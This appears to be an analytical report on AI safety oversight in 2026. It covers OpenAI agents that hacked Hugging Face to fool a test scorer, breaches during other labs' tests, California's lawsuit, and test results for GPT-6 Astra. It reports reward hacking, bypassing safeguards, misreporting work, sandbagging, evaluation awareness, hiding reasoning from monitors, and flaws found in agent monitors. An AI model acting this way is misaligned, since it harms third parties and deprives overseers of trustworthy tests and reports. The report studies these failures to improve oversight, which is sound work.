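OpenAI had three chances to stop the agents, in May, on 27 June and on 5 July. If each had an even chance of leading to a halt, the probability that all three would fail was higher than one in eight, because the chances were not independent. The leaders who handled the July incident lacked information that other staff had gathered in May and June, so they probably underestimated the danger for the same reason that nobody had stopped the agents earlier. The Safety Advisory Group and the board committee could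 not make up for this unless someone told them.

OpenAI's *The Hugging Face incident and the road ahead* (2026) says that automated monitors were already reading the reasoning of many models in training and most of the company's coding agents, but did not run on the evaluations in which the attack began. OpenAI says its current monitors would have alerted the security team more than a day before the break-in. That is plausible, but OpenAI improved the monitors after the attack, knowing how it happened, so it is weak evidence that they would catch a different failure. An earlier alert would also have helped only if someone had acted on it.

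The attack was partly caused by the test's design. Before the attack, none of OpenAI's models had ever solved 198 of the 898 ExploitGym tasks, and some tasks may have had no solution. OpenAI gave some agents far more time to reason than its customers' agents get, and these agents rarely gave up. The unsolved tasks made up 22% of the test but 93% of the tasks mentioned on the message board during the attack, so each was about 47 times as likely to be mentioned as any other task. OpenAI later found that the main model's training had sometimes rewarded cheating. A reviewer of the test's design could have asked in advance what an agent would do with an impossible task and no good way to stop.

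METR and Redwood Research, another non-profit that studies AI safety, investigated the agents' behaviour at OpenAI's invitation. *Brief independent investigation of agents’ behavior, reasoning and collaboration* (Wijk, Cotra and Greenblatt, 2026) found that about 1,200 agents had used the message board and about 700 had joined the attack. The agents attacked mainly to find out how the test's automatic scorer worked so that they could fool it. The inquiry did not cover OpenAI's own investigation, its repairs or the effectiveness of its safeguards. The investigators therefore confirmed much of what the agents did, but did not establish why OpenAI's staff let the tests continue.

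OpenAI's two publications of 26 August differ slightly on whether it should have responded earlier. It wrote in the technical report that some early signs "could have triggered an earlier response", but in the shorter account that they "should have", and there it also admitted weaknesses in how it had escalated warnings. Forlini (2026), in *OpenAI, independent firms publish reports on rogue AI attack on Hugging Face*, notes that OpenAI left out the instructions it had given the agents.

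### A rule for when to stop

OpenAI paused some training after the attack, and later shelved another model, GPT-6.1 Astra. It also said it was clarifying who must respond to a warning, who can stop a run and who can approve restarting it. For the most severe alerts, OpenAI now expects staff to pause the activity unless they can establish within 30 minutes that the alert is false. This reverses the burden of proof that applied on 27 June, when the test continued because nobody had shown that it must stop. NASA's managers had placed the same burden on the engineers worried about Columbia.

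A simple calculation shows why staff should not wait until they are confident. Suppose that pausing a test costs $100,000 and that letting dangerous agents continue would cause $100 million of damage. Pausing is worthwhile if the chance of such damage is above 0.1%, because:

$100,000 / $100,000,000 = 0.001

Now suppose that most of the damage falls on third parties and the company expects to pay only $5 million. The threshold then rises to 2%, so a company that considers only its own losses will wait for evidence 20 times as strong. Hugging Face, which had no part in OpenAI's decisions, was one such third party. This is a reason for someone outside the company to have a say in the threshold, even if employees apply it.

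The 30-minute rule still depends on how staff classify alerts, and it changes little if a tired engineer can mark an alert as moderate and go back to sleep. OpenAI says it eventually wants systems that shut down severe problems automatically, which would remove this weakness but add another component that could fail.

### California's lawsuit against OpenAI

On 16 November 2026 Rob Bonta, California's attorney general, sued OpenAI over the attack. His *Complaint for Abatement, Injunction, Civil Penalties, and Other Equitable Relief* alleges that OpenAI knowingly tested dangerous models in a flawed environment without proper oversight, broke its own internal policies and misled the public about its safeguards. He calls the attack "the predictable result of an internal culture" that puts growth and rapid development ahead of safety.

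Many of the facts behind these claims are undisputed. OpenAI has itself disclosed the warnings in May and June, the restart in July and the missing monitors. The allegation concerns why these things happened. Staff may have let the test continue because they felt pressure to finish it, as Bonta's account of the culture would suggest. They may also have misjudged an unfamiliar danger, or assumed another team was handling it. The decision on 27 June fits all three explanations. Internal messages and testimony could help a court choose between them, as they helped investigators at NASA and Boeing.

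Bonta and OpenAI give different accounts of how the company learned of its loss of control. Bonta writes that OpenAI claims to have learned of it from Hugging Face. In its technical report, OpenAI says that its own monitor raised an alert on 19 July, and that it made the connection after contacting Hugging Face the next day.

Bonta also alleges that OpenAI admitted to his office that it had lost control of agents more than 80 times during testing, and that it refused to give details of all the incidents. IBTimes UK's *California Sues OpenAI as 'Public Nuisance' Over Alleged Safety Failures* cautions that these are cases the company reported, not 80 confirmed cyberattacks. Some may have been trivial. Nobody can say whether 80 is a high number without knowing how many tests OpenAI ran and how serious each case was.

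OpenAI's spokesman, Drew Pusateri, replied that the lawsuit singles OpenAI out over "a challenge that's been identified by every major AI lab", according to CBS News' *California AG sues OpenAI over Hugging Face hack*. He said the company had made an extensive and transparent effort to understand and address the problem, and would keep working with the attorney general. Similar failures at other companies would weaken the claim that OpenAI's culture is unusually bad, but would not show that its culture was good enough.

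According to Associated Press' *California Sues OpenAI, Seeking Court-Ordered Changes After the Hugging Face Hack* (2026), Bonta wants the court to order changes in how OpenAI works and make it give up any profits from the alleged misconduct. He also seeks penalties of $2,500 from each defendant for each violation. If the court counted each of 80 incidents as one violation by each of the two named defendants, the penalties would total $400,000, a tiny sum for OpenAI. The court might count violations very differently, but an order to change OpenAI's practices would probably matter more than the penalties. That order would come from an authority OpenAI can't overrule, but months or years after the harm.

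### Breaches during other companies' tests

In the weeks after the attack on Hugging Face, Anthropic and Meta said that their models had also hacked real systems during pre-release tests, Axios reports. Anadolu Agency's *Anthropic says Claude models breached 3 organizations during cybersecurity tests* (July 2026) reports that three of Anthropic's models broke into three organisations during misconfigured tests dating back to April. Malicious software from one of the models, Mythos 5, ran on 15 systems. Google's models were also involved in breaches during tests. Irregular, an outside firm that specialises in testing how well AI models can hack, ran some of the tests in which breaches occurred.

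These cases are a problem for the oversight view because formal testing by specialists caused the harm. Evaluators test for hacking skill to protect the public, and they often switch off safeguards so that a model can't appear weaker than it is. This makes the model most dangerous during the test, which can then cause an accident, as a safety test did at Chernobyl. Without these tests, some of the victims would have escaped harm, but developers would have released the models without knowing what they could do.

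Either the developer or the testing firm could have prevented a breach during an outside test by limiting the model to practice targets. The word "misconfigured" suggests that people believed the models were confined and had not knowingly accepted the risk. When two organisations share a test, each may assume that the other has checked the confinement. This is Sagan's problem of social shirking, although nobody has shown that it caused these breaches. Anthropic disclosed its cases nine days after OpenAI announced its own, so it may have found them only when it reviewed old tests.

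More testing also means more opportunities for a breach. Suppose that each hacking test has a 0.5% chance of causing one and that the tests are independent. A company that runs 200 tests a year then has a 63% chance of at least one breach:

1 − 0.995²⁰⁰ ≈ 0.63

Laws that require more frequent tests would increase this chance unless the tests became safer. A company could add an independent check by having someone who neither built the test nor depends on its results inspect the confinement before the model runs. Its engineers could also reduce the danger by running the test on machines with no route to the internet, although a less realistic test may reveal less about the model.

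### How the two views explain these cases

Supporters of Musk's view can point out that the most dramatic attack happened at a company with many safety staff and detailed procedures, while xAI has not reported a similar attack by its agents. This counts against the idea that a safety department guarantees safety. But it doesn't show that xAI's approach is safer, because OpenAI may have run more dangerous tests, with more capable models, or may have disclosed more. A few specialists and a routine test, such as a test of how Grok answers an extremist, might also have caught the kind of failures Grok had in 2025.

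A more careful defence of the culture view would be that OpenAI's culture failed. A sailor who saw danger on an aircraft carrier could have halted operations without permission, but at OpenAI a team noticed agents breaking the rules in May and the tests went on into July. This is a fair criticism of OpenAI, but if every accident counts as proof of a bad culture, no accident could refute the claim that culture is enough. To test the claim, someone would have to judge a company's culture before an accident happened. OpenAI and Anthropic shared the top grade in the AI Safety Index of December 2025, and both later had breaches. The best practice outsiders could identify at the time was therefore not enough, although the top grade was only a C+.

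The oversight view faces the same difficulty, because its supporters can answer every failure by saying that the checks were not independent enough. Still, some of these cases suggest which kind of independence was missing. A review just before release could not have prevented the attack on Hugging Face, because the agents did the damage during internal tests, and OpenAI never intended to release the main model. An outsider would have needed to see the company's internal alerts and have the power to halt a test. An outsider who could only see the alerts might have noticed the danger, as others did, while the test continued.

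In both the GPT-4o launch and the Hugging Face attack, employees saw a sign of trouble, but no rule required a halt. A company can write such a rule without hiring an outsider. It is harder to predict whether the company will follow the rule when a halt would delay an important model, and on that question supporters of independent oversight have the stronger argument.

### Companies that disclose more look worse

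Publicly known incidents are a poor basis for comparing companies. Suppose one company has 40 incidents and discloses 80% of them, while another has 100 and discloses 10%. The public will know of 32 at the first and 10 at the second, and will probably conclude that the second is safer, even though it had more incidents. OpenAI published a detailed account of its failures, which Bonta and other critics can now quote. xAI's faults became known mainly because Grok posts its answers in public. Neither record shows what happens in other companies' private tests.

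METR documented dozens more incidents across all the major AI companies in its Frontier Risk Report, according to The Decoder's *After Hugging Face incident, METR urges independent root cause investigations*. METR wants companies to log such incidents systematically and have the most serious ones investigated in depth, ideally by independent researchers. Companies would also need to record how many tests they ran, since a company that runs ten times as many tests will have more incidents even if it is equally careful.

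The lawsuit could make companies more reluctant to publish such records. If disclosure mainly supplies evidence to prosecutors, a company's lawyers will advise it to say less. Bonta's complaint that OpenAI withheld information suggests a partial remedy, which is to punish concealment more severely than a promptly reported incident. Outsiders would still need a way to find out what a company had concealed.

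## What formal tests of AI models can show

Before the attack on Hugging Face, OpenAI's staff saw agents breaking the rules, but nothing required the staff to stop the test. A formal testing protocol can create such a requirement for dangers the developer foresees, because the developer decides in advance what it will do if a result is bad. OpenAI's *GPT-6 Astra System Card* (2026) describes how the company tested Astra, a model it released in September 2026. The test results changed what OpenAI did.

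### From a named harm to a decision

A full protocol has seven steps: naming a harm, setting a threshold, choosing tasks, drawing out the model's best performance, applying the pass mark, testing the safeguards and deciding what to do.

OpenAI's frontier safety framework, the Preparedness Framework, lists harms that include cyberattacks, biological and chemical weapons, and AI that improves AI. For cyberattacks, OpenAI considers two routes to severe harm: a criminal could use the model, or the model could attack someone without being told to. Each route needs its own tests, because a model that refuses criminals' requests may still break rules while doing legitimate tasks.

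Developers must also decide how much capability is too much. OpenAI's *Path to Astra* (2026) puts a model at the Critical level for cybersecurity if it can either find and exploit previously unknown flaws of every severity in many well-protected critical systems without human help, or plan and carry out a new kind of attack on a well-protected target when given only a general goal. OpenAI first published the framework in December 2023, according to Help Net Security's *OpenAI locks down Astra over potential critical cyber capabilities* (2026), so it had committed to testing for such dangers long before Astra.

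Testers then need tasks that show whether a model meets these conditions. Astra scored 100% on ExploitBench, which measures whether a model can turn known flaws into working attacks. But its training data might have included the answers, so OpenAI built a new version from 20 serious flaws that became public between June and August 2026, all in V8, the part of the Chrome browser that runs programs in web pages. Astra did far better on these than its predecessor, GPT-5.6 Sol, and found and used two unreported flaws during the test. Experts also had it attack a well-protected browser and operating system, and it built working attacks on both. The experts' test was more relevant, since a test made of known flaws can't show directly whether a model finds unknown ones.

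A test shows only what the model did under the conditions the testers set. A dangerous model may look harmless if it has poor tools or too little time, or if its refusals are left on. OpenAI therefore published hacking results for a version of Astra with fewer restrictions than ordinary users face. Testing with fewer restrictions also raises the risk of a breach during the test.

Applying the pass mark was partly a matter of judgement, because OpenAI did not say how many systems count as "many" or what score makes a model Critical. It considered the results together and concluded that Astra was Critical. This worked because Astra's results were so striking, but a closer case would be open to dispute. OpenAI did settle where the burden of proof lay. In *Responding to the next frontier of critical cyber capabilities* (2026), published on 7 August, OpenAI said it could not rule out that Astra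 was Critical, and it strengthened its precautions more than three weeks before it was sure.

Critical is also the highest level. GPT-6.2 Astra, which OpenAI released on 17 November, ran code of its choice in 53.5% of attempts to exploit a set of recent browser flaws, compared with 31.5% for GPT-6 Astra, according to Infobae's *OpenAI lanzó GPT-6.2 y limitó su ayuda en ciberseguridad* (2026). Both models have the same rating. Mowshowitz suggests in *GPT-6.2 Astra and Sol* that there should perhaps be a higher level to test for. Without one, further gains in hacking skill can't trigger anything new.

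### Testing the safeguards

Once a model has crossed a threshold, the next question is whether its safeguards are good enough. OpenAI tested Astra with jailbreaks, which are prompts that people or other models write to get around a model's refusals. In a set of cyber jailbreaks, Astra refused 91.5% of the requests and GPT-5.6 Sol refused 59%.

This is a large improvement, but an attacker can try more than once. If each attempt succeeded independently at these rates, the chance that at least one of ten would get through is:

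1 − 0.915¹⁰ ≈ 59% for Astra

1 − 0.59¹⁰ ≈ 99% for GPT-5.6 Sol

Real attempts are not independent, and a model that has refused one trick may refuse similar ones. OpenAI also chose difficult prompts and tested the model without the separate filters that protect the public version. Still, a refusal rate above 90% can make a model seem safer than it is, because an attacker can try repeatedly. Gray Swan, a company that tests AI systems against attacks, hid malicious instructions in material that the models had to read and estimated the chance that at least one of 15 attempts would succeed. The estimate was 8.5% for Astra and 27.0% for GPT-5.6 Sol.

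For the danger that the model itself misbehaves, OpenAI put both models in situations that tempted them to break a rule. These were some of the results:

| Situation | Unwanted behaviour | GPT-5.6 Sol | GPT-6 Astra |
|---|---|---|---|
| An automatic reviewer has blocked an action | Trying to get round the reviewer | 5% | 0% |
| A warning or access barrier stands in the way | Looking for a way round it | 64% | 19% |
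| A hacking task is nearly impossible | Attacking a decoy outside the task | 55.4% | 0% |
| A message board contains improper instructions | Following them | 52% | 0% |
| Simulated office work | Causing unintended harm | 18.8% | 3.4% |

OpenAI designed the decoy test in response to the Hugging Face attack. It took some of the hardest ExploitGym tasks and planted a second, easier target in the surrounding systems. A well-behaved model should leave this decoy alone, however often it fails at the assigned task. Astra left the decoy alone every time and solved the assigned task in 1.3% of attempts.

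A model can do well in such a test because it was trained on something very similar. OpenAI says it did not train Astra on such decoys, though it did penalise cheating in other tasks. It built the first two tests in the table after Astra's training finished. The results are therefore some evidence that better behaviour carries over to new situations. But OpenAI warns that even a score of zero does not establish that Astra would respect every limit, since the decoy test used only two planted targets and one unusual kind of task.

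OpenAI judged that the safeguards reduced the risk enough for release. Ordinary users received a version that refuses advanced hacking work. A small group of testers got the full ability first, and approved security workers were to get it next. However, Axios' *OpenAI to limit access to Astra's most powerful cyber tools* (2026) reported that false alarms from the safeguards could interrupt legitimate tasks, including some unrelated to cybersecurity.

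### Decisions that the results changed

It is hard to tell how much the tests delayed Astra. OpenAI's *Pacing model development in an era of cyber-critical capabilities* (2026) gives both the Hugging Face attack and the early evidence about Astra as reasons for stronger safeguards, and OpenAI might have held back some training after the attack even without the tests. The restricted access is more clearly an effect of the tests, because it applies to the ability the tests measured.

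The restriction became harder to interpret in November. On the 5th, OpenAI released GPT-6 Cyber, a model for finding and exploiting flaws, to a few vetted customers, according to CNA's *OpenAI launches GPT-6 Cyber with 'Critical' cybersecurity rating*. GPT-6.2 went on general sale 12 days later, and PYMNTS's *OpenAI Unlocks Cyber Power as Google Slashes AI Costs* argued that anyone could now buy comparable abilities. Yet Infobae reports that OpenAI tightened the default limits on GPT-6.2, and that it is less useful than GPT-6 Astra even for permitted security work. Both accounts may be right if the model has the abilities but its refusals keep most users from them. Public safety would then depend on those refusals. In early tests, GPT-6.2 resisted jailbreaks less well than GPT-6 Astra, and OpenAI adjusted the model's refusals in response.

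The shelving of GPT-6.1 Astra is a stronger case, because the company gave up a planned product. On 28 September 2026 OpenAI said it would not release the model in October. Mint's *OpenAI pauses GPT-6.1 Astra release over safety concerns* reports that in internal tests the model sometimes carried on without asking permission, used outside tools when this was unsafe and misreported what it had done. It was less likely than earlier models to give up on hard tasks, so OpenAI had to choose between persistence and restraint. *OpenAI shelves next-gen GPT-6.1 Astra model release over safety concerns* (Rai, 2026) quotes Saachi Jain, OpenAI's head of safety systems, saying the model "didn't quite meet the bar". OpenAI planned to keep the underlying model and train it further, according to Asianet Newsable's *OpenAI Shelves Next-Gen ‘GPT-6.1 Astra’ Over Safety Failures*.

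The decision came at a bad time commercially, a day before OpenAI's developer conference and on the day Anthropic launched a rival model. But OpenAI was also facing lawsuits and a Senate hearing, which may have made caution more attractive. None of these reports includes the standard a model had to meet for release. Seven weeks later OpenAI released GPT-6.2 Astra, which was more likely than GPT-6 Astra to leave out known obstacles when it reported on its work, a fault similar to one that had kept GPT-6.1 from release. GPT-6.2 may have had the fault in a milder form, or OpenAI may have become more willing to accept it. Outsiders could tell which if OpenAI published its standard.

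OpenAI designed most of these tests, ran them and decided what the results meant. The two cases are therefore more direct evidence for formal testing than for independent oversight. A supporter of the culture view can fairly say that the builders stopped themselves, but the builders used written thresholds, specialist testers and a head of safety systems rather than relying on good habits alone.

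### Three answers to one question

Transformer's *GPT-5.6 cheats so much its testers couldn’t measure it* explains how the non-profit evaluator METR measures the length of the tasks a model can complete. METR gives the model more than 100 programming tasks that take people between a few minutes and a day, then estimates the model's *time horizon*, the task length at which it would succeed half the time.

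GPT-5.6 Sol cheated more often than any public model METR had tested in this way. In one task it extracted hidden source code that gave away the expected answer. METR (2026) calculated the time horizon in three ways:

| Treatment of cheating | Estimate | 95% confidence interval |
|---|---|---|
| Count it as failure, METR's usual rule | 11.3 hours | 5 to 40 hours |
| Leave those attempts out | 71 hours | 13 to 11,400 hours |
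| Count it as success | More than 270 hours | Outside the reliable range |

Suppose, for example, that a model attempts ten tasks that each take a person 20 hours. It solves three honestly, cheats on four and fails three. If cheating counts as failure, it succeeds 30% of the time, so its horizon is below 20 hours. If cheating counts as success, the rate is 70% and the horizon is above 20 hours. If the testers discard those four attempts, it succeeds on three of six, so its horizon is exactly 20 hours, but the estimate rests on less evidence. The longest tasks affect a high estimate most, and METR had no data for several of them once it excluded the cheating.

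None of these rules is correct for every purpose. An employer who wants working software should count cheating as failure. But a model that cheats might have been able to solve the task honestly, so 11.3 hours may understate its ability, and breaking into the scoring system is a sign of hacking skill. METR considered none of the three figures a robust measurement. It still concluded that the model could not fully automate AI research, a judgement based on other test scores that OpenAI had supplied and on the general trend in AI progress.

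### Models that recognise a test

*Evaluation awareness*, a model's recognition that someone is testing it, may be a more serious problem than cheating, because it can be invisible. A language model can learn to recognise tests without anyone intending it, whereas Volkswagen's engineers deliberately wrote software that detected the emissions test. Apollo Research and OpenAI reported in September 2025 that the rate of evaluation awareness rose from 2% to 20.6% in an experimental training run.

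Suppose a model never breaks rules when it recognises a test, but otherwise breaks them in 10% of cases. If it recognises 20% of tests, testers will measure a rate of 8%. If a later version recognises 90% of them, they will measure 1%. The later version will seem eight times as safe, although it behaves the same in real work.

Astra's results raise this difficulty. In June, METR found GPT-5.6 Sol's open misbehaviour partly reassuring, because it suggested that OpenAI would also notice worse tendencies. METR added that it might become more worried if later models misbehaved much less, since those models might have learned to avoid detection. About ten weeks later, OpenAI reported that the rate of attacks on decoys had fallen from 55.4% to zero.

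Better training may well explain the fall, but other findings make it hard to be sure. OpenAI's *Safety overview* (2026) reports that Astra has more control than GPT-5.6 Sol over its *chain of thought*, the reasoning it writes out before answering, and is less likely to include incriminating information in it. When testers told Astra to do badly on purpose, it could do so undetected. OpenAI found that without such instructions, Astra broke fewer rules than its predecessor. But the company relies partly on reading the chain of thought to find out whether a model is behaving well because it suspects a test, and a model may suspect one without writing this down.

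GPT-6.2 Astra showed more signs of recognizing when it was being tested than GPT-6 Astra did. Mowshowitz suspects that it deliberately underperformed on tests of biological knowledge, where OpenAI's own results showed little progress while one outside group found large improvements. That is possible, but OpenAI and the outside group used different tests, which could also explain the disagreement.

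Evaluation awareness does not always make a model look safer. In a post of 3 December, OpenAI described research in which models that reasoned more about how they would be graded obeyed warnings more often in real work than in similar tests. One possible reason is that a model that recognises a barrier as artificial treats bypassing it as harmless. Testers therefore cannot correct for evaluation awareness by assuming that models always behave worse in real use than in tests.

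More realistic tests help because real tasks give a model fewer clues that it is being tested. Before releasing Astra, OpenAI had it carry out, in simulation, more than 54,000 tasks that employees had given to Codex, the company's programming tool. Astra received about 53% fewer flags for serious misbehaviour than GPT-5.6 Sol. OpenAI treats this result mainly as a guide to risk inside the company, because its engineers may ask for different things than its customers do.

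A model can behave differently outside a test even if it never suspects that it is being tested. Alex Mallen of Redwood Research told NPR that it is "very difficult to make sure that these results actually tell us much" beyond the settings in which testers ran the model. Anka Reuel, who studies AI evaluation at Stanford, said that evaluations become less accurate as systems grow more complex, because results can vary for more reasons. Mint reports that Astra did better than its predecessor in OpenAI's tests of obedience but was more likely to carry out unauthorised attacks in simulations by the UK AI Security Institute.

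### When an imperfect test is better than judgement

The usual reply is that developers will decide whether to release models anyway, and that a flawed test is better than an unrecorded impression. The evaluators NPR interviewed do see value in their work. Conrad Stosz of Transluce called test results some of the best evidence the industry has about the safety of its models. Mallen thinks there is now strong evidence that when current models cheat, they are not pursuing goals beyond the task at hand.

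People can also correct a written result, unlike an executive's unrecorded feeling that a model is safe. Nineteen days after Astra's release, OpenAI revised some of its published scores on health questions because it had set up the test wrongly. It had earlier added a warning that the absence of failures in its alignment tests did not establish reliability.

But a test can be worse than judgement if people trust it too much. Before OpenAI released the flattering version of GPT-4o, experienced staff felt something was wrong, but good test results helped outweigh their doubts.

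One condition is that the developer fixes the threshold and the scoring rules in advance. Otherwise, in the case of GPT-5.6 Sol, a company that wanted to reassure a regulator could have chosen 11.3 hours, and one that wanted to impress investors could have chosen 270 hours. METR's usual rule deserves some trust because METR adopted it before knowing what result it would produce for this model.

The other condition is that failing the test has a consequence. A test that cannot affect a decision only produces a record, however accurate. OpenAI's tests of Astra met this condition, since the Critical rating required stronger safeguards during development and before release. In a post of 18 November, OpenAI said that its teams must now provide stronger evidence of a model's good behaviour throughout training, even though this slows releases. This matters because the attack on Hugging Face happened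 before there was a release to approve.

### Anthropic's changed commitment

A company can remove consequences it has set for itself. Anthropic's frontier safety framework, the Responsible Scaling Policy, used to include a pledge to pause development if the company lacked adequate safeguards. The third version, which took effect on 24 February 2026, dropped that pledge. According to Semafor's *Anthropic eases AI safety restrictions to avoid slowing development* (2026), Anthropic would no longer pause if it lacked a significant lead over a competitor. The new policy relies more on published safety plans and risk reports.

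There is a reasonable case for the change. If a careful developer pauses while a careless one continues, the public faces much the same danger and the careful developer loses influence over what happens next. A company may also be unlikely to keep a promise that would ruin it, in which case withdrawing the promise openly is more honest than breaking it under pressure.

But the change weakens the link between a test result and what Anthropic must do about it. Under the old pledge, Anthropic had to know what its model could do and whether its safeguards were adequate. It now also has to judge how close its rivals are, which tests of its own model can't measure. Leading developers are often only months apart, so each could usually find a competitor close enough to justify continuing. If they all adopted the same exception, they might all continue despite dangerous test results.

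Anthropic tests its models and publishes the results. Its *System Card* for Claude Opus 5 (July 2026) said that the company had assessed an earlier model, Fable 5, as posing very low alignment risk and had found no new concerns in Opus 5. The later card for Fable 5.1 and Mythos 5.1 reported greater uncertainty because of the incidents during hacking tests. It is useful for readers to see how the company's opinion changes, but such changes don't commit the company to any particular action.

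Companies need to revise thresholds as they learn more, as Karnofsky argues, so banning changes would be a poor remedy. The Columbia accident investigators proposed a better one for NASA, letting only an authority with no responsibility for the schedule waive technical requirements. An AI company could apply the same rule to its pass marks, so that the people waiting to release a model could request a change but not approve it.

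## Outside evaluators inside AI companies

Outsiders can judge a company's safety only from what the company lets them see. Since GPT-4, OpenAI has let outside groups test early versions of its models before release. In autumn 2026, Anthropic and OpenAI began letting outside evaluators work with internal systems and staff. These arrangements are too new to have much of a record, but earlier reviews, with narrower access, give some idea of what outsiders can find.

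### What earlier reviews found

Anthropic argued in its February 2026 Risk Report that there was very little risk that Claude Opus 4.6, or any less capable Anthropic model, would cause a catastrophe by automating research and development. Part of its evidence was a survey about how staff used the model. METR (2026) found that the evidence did not support the conclusion. The survey's sample was too small, its questions were too coarse, and METR's own research had found that people judge such matters poorly. Anthropic had also counted one missing answer as a "no", and it had overlooked the possibility that AI could greatly accelerate research long before it could do all of it.

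METR still agreed that the risk was very low, based on its own tests and the lack of public reports of Opus 4.6 automating any important field. But it did not accept the method Anthropic had used to reach that conclusion, which could give a wrong answer about a more capable model. METR expected Anthropic to revise the report and published a second review to cover the expected changes. In March, METR had similarly reviewed two versions of Anthropic's report on the risk of sabotage by Opus 4.6, written about three weeks apart.

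METR had more information than the public did. METR's *Updated Review of "Risks from automated R&D" section* (2026) lists material METR still had from its previous review, including five passages missing from the public version of the report, a draft of an internal review, and answers to more than two dozen questions.

Outsiders have also attacked the companies' safeguards directly. METR reports that one of its staff spent three weeks testing part of the system that monitors agents inside Anthropic and found several new vulnerabilities. In October 2026 it reported that one of its employees and one from Redwood Research had spent three weeks doing the same at OpenAI, with similar results. These are the clearest cases of outsiders finding faults that builders had missed. Either company could have told its own engineers to attack the monitors, as a supporter of the culture view might point out,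 but if one or two people could find new faults in a few weeks, nobody inside had done it thoroughly.

Outside evaluators sometimes find what the developer already knows. OpenAI's own system card for GPT-5.6 Sol described misbehaviour similar to the cheating that METR found. Transformer notes that in about one in 400 coding tasks taken from OpenAI's staff, the model did something a reasonable user would strongly object to. METR mainly added a warning about the time-horizon estimates. The UK AI Security Institute's simulations of GPT-6 Astra added more, because their results were less favourable than OpenAI's own.

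In May 2026 METR published a broader assessment, for which Anthropic, Google, Meta and OpenAI gave it their most capable internal models. METR's *Progress Report* (2026) summarises the conclusion that agents inside AI companies plausibly had the ability and the motive to start operating on a small scale without human knowledge. Two months later, OpenAI's agents attacked Hugging Face. The public warning was too general for OpenAI's staff to know from it which test to stop. But according to METR's *Frontier Risk Report (February to March 2026)* (2026), each company also received a private report, so OpenAI may have had a more specific warning. After receiving these reports, the companies approved which non-public information METR could publish.

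### A threshold that may already have been crossed

METR's most detailed review of a company so far concerns a promise in Anthropic's frontier safety framework. Rodriguez explains in *Is Anthropic on the cusp of RSI?* that Anthropic set a threshold at the point where its AI speeds up research enough to make two years of progress in one. By then, the company plans to have made its models harder to steal and to be monitoring everything that happens in its AI development. In August 2026, Anthropic said it did not believe its models had reached this threshold and invited METR to check.

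METR spent 11 weeks on the question and published its report on 5 November. Mowshowitz's *AI R&D Is Accelerating Towards Potential RSI in 2027* reproduces METR's list of what it could examine, including test scores for unreleased models, figures on computing power, internal surveys and about 15 interviews with key staff. Anthropic withheld a few items as too sensitive.

Since October 2025, Anthropic's models had improved on benchmarks about 1.9 times as fast as before, with a 95% confidence interval of 1.5 to 2.8. Overall, METR estimated that progress had roughly doubled in speed, though a true figure of 1.3 or 3 times would not have surprised it. According to Rodriguez, METR's best guess was that about 80% of the acceleration came from Anthropic's use of its own AI.

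These figures don't settle whether Anthropic has crossed its threshold. If the threshold counts only the acceleration due to AI, and progress is twice as fast as before, the relevant figure is:

1 + 0.8 × (2 − 1) = 1.8

That is just under the threshold of 2. The same calculation gives 1.24 for METR's low figure and 2.6 for its high one. Ajeya Cotra, who works at METR, thinks Anthropic has already crossed the threshold. But the range is too wide for Anthropic to show that it is below the threshold or for anyone else to show that it is above, so the decision depends on who has the burden of proof, as it did when NASA's engineers asked for pictures of Columbia's wing.

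The interviews and surveys would have been a poor substitute for the other data. The Indian Express' *How is Anthropic using AI to speed up its own development?* reports that staff using the most capable internal model said it made them about 12 times as productive on average, but progress had only doubled. Faster individual work doesn't necessarily speed up a whole company by the same amount, since experiments still take time to run. People may also be overestimating the help they get, and METR had warned about such surveys in May.

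METR had also criticised Anthropic in May for overlooking large accelerations that fall short of full automation, and by November METR had found one. Anthropic had at least partly noticed it, since Mowshowitz notes that a system card published six weeks earlier estimated a speed-up of at least 1.5 times. In a statement reproduced in ETV Bharat's *Anthropic Is Rapidly Accelerating AI Development Amid Slowdown Calls* (2026), Sam McCandlish, an Anthropic co-founder who leads much of its safety work, said that many of METR's conclusions matched his own. The public therefore probably learned more from the review than Anthropic did. The review is good evidence that outsiders can verify a company's claims about itself, but weaker evidence that they notice things its engineers cannot.

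The public also had to take much of the report on trust. METR gave Anthropic a report of about 100 pages, and Anthropic removed most of the evidence METR had found most informative. Under their agreement, METR could only say that Anthropic had made cuts and which findings depended on the removed evidence. McCandlish accepted that this made METR's work harder to check. He said publishing the causes of the acceleration would reveal commercial secrets and could show others how to go faster, which would make the risks worse.

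Both of McCandlish's reasons are plausible, but only the second concerns the public's safety. A reader can't tell which reason justified a particular cut, but someone who has seen the full report could. Mowshowitz wants Congress to subpoena it. A company could also give the full version to its board, or to a government agency that can keep it secret. McCandlish promised Anthropic's own report within weeks, covering where the company stands in relation to its policy and the steps it will take to strengthen safety and security. If those steps include the protections the threshold calls for, METR's review will have helped change what Anthropic does, even if Anthropic doesn't agree that it has crossed the threshold.

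### Investigating an incident

Investigating an incident requires different access from reviewing a company's arguments. On 28 July 2026, METR published a proposal for how outsiders could investigate agents that act against people's intentions. It covers the questions to answer, the access investigators might need and how to share the findings. A month later, METR published its inquiry with Redwood Research into the behaviour of the agents that attacked Hugging Face. The investigators spent a total of six days on site and delegated much of the analysis to AI agents.

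They had little choice about the second part, because a few people could not have read the records of about 1,200 agents in six days. AI readers are fast and don't get tired. But if they are similar to the models under investigation, they may accept as normal what those models considered normal, which would be a shared blind spot. Investigators can test for this by rereading a random sample of the records that the AI readers marked as harmless. If they reread 60 and find no mistakes, the 95% upper bound on the share of mistakes is about 5%:

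1 − 0.05^(1/60) ≈ 0.049

A sample can only rule out frequent mistakes, because 5% of a large collection could still be thousands of records. The sample might easily leave out a single message that explains the whole attack.

Investigators on a short visit also have to rely on whatever records the company has kept. If they arrive weeks after a test, they can read the agent's messages, but they may not learn why an on-call engineer let the test continue unless that engineer talks to them. An embedded evaluator could have asked the engineer while the test was running.

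### Anthropic's three tiers and OpenAI's four agreements

On 12 September 2026, Dario Amodei promised to give a team of outside evaluators ongoing, employee-like access to Anthropic, and Sam Altman pledged that OpenAI would do the same. Reuters reported in October that, in negotiations over the details, both companies had wanted significant control over what evaluators could publish, to protect their trade secrets. Anthropic then became more open, according to a person quoted in CNA's *Anthropic grants outside evaluator METR employee-level access in AI safety push*.

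Anthropic announced on 15 October that six METR employees now have company hardware, office space and access to internal systems, roughly what its own risk assessment teams have. They cannot access customer data, legally privileged information or the architecture of the models. Anthropic also encourages its staff to share information with METR as they would with colleagues who work on alignment, according to UA.News' *Anthropic grants six METR researchers employee-level access*.

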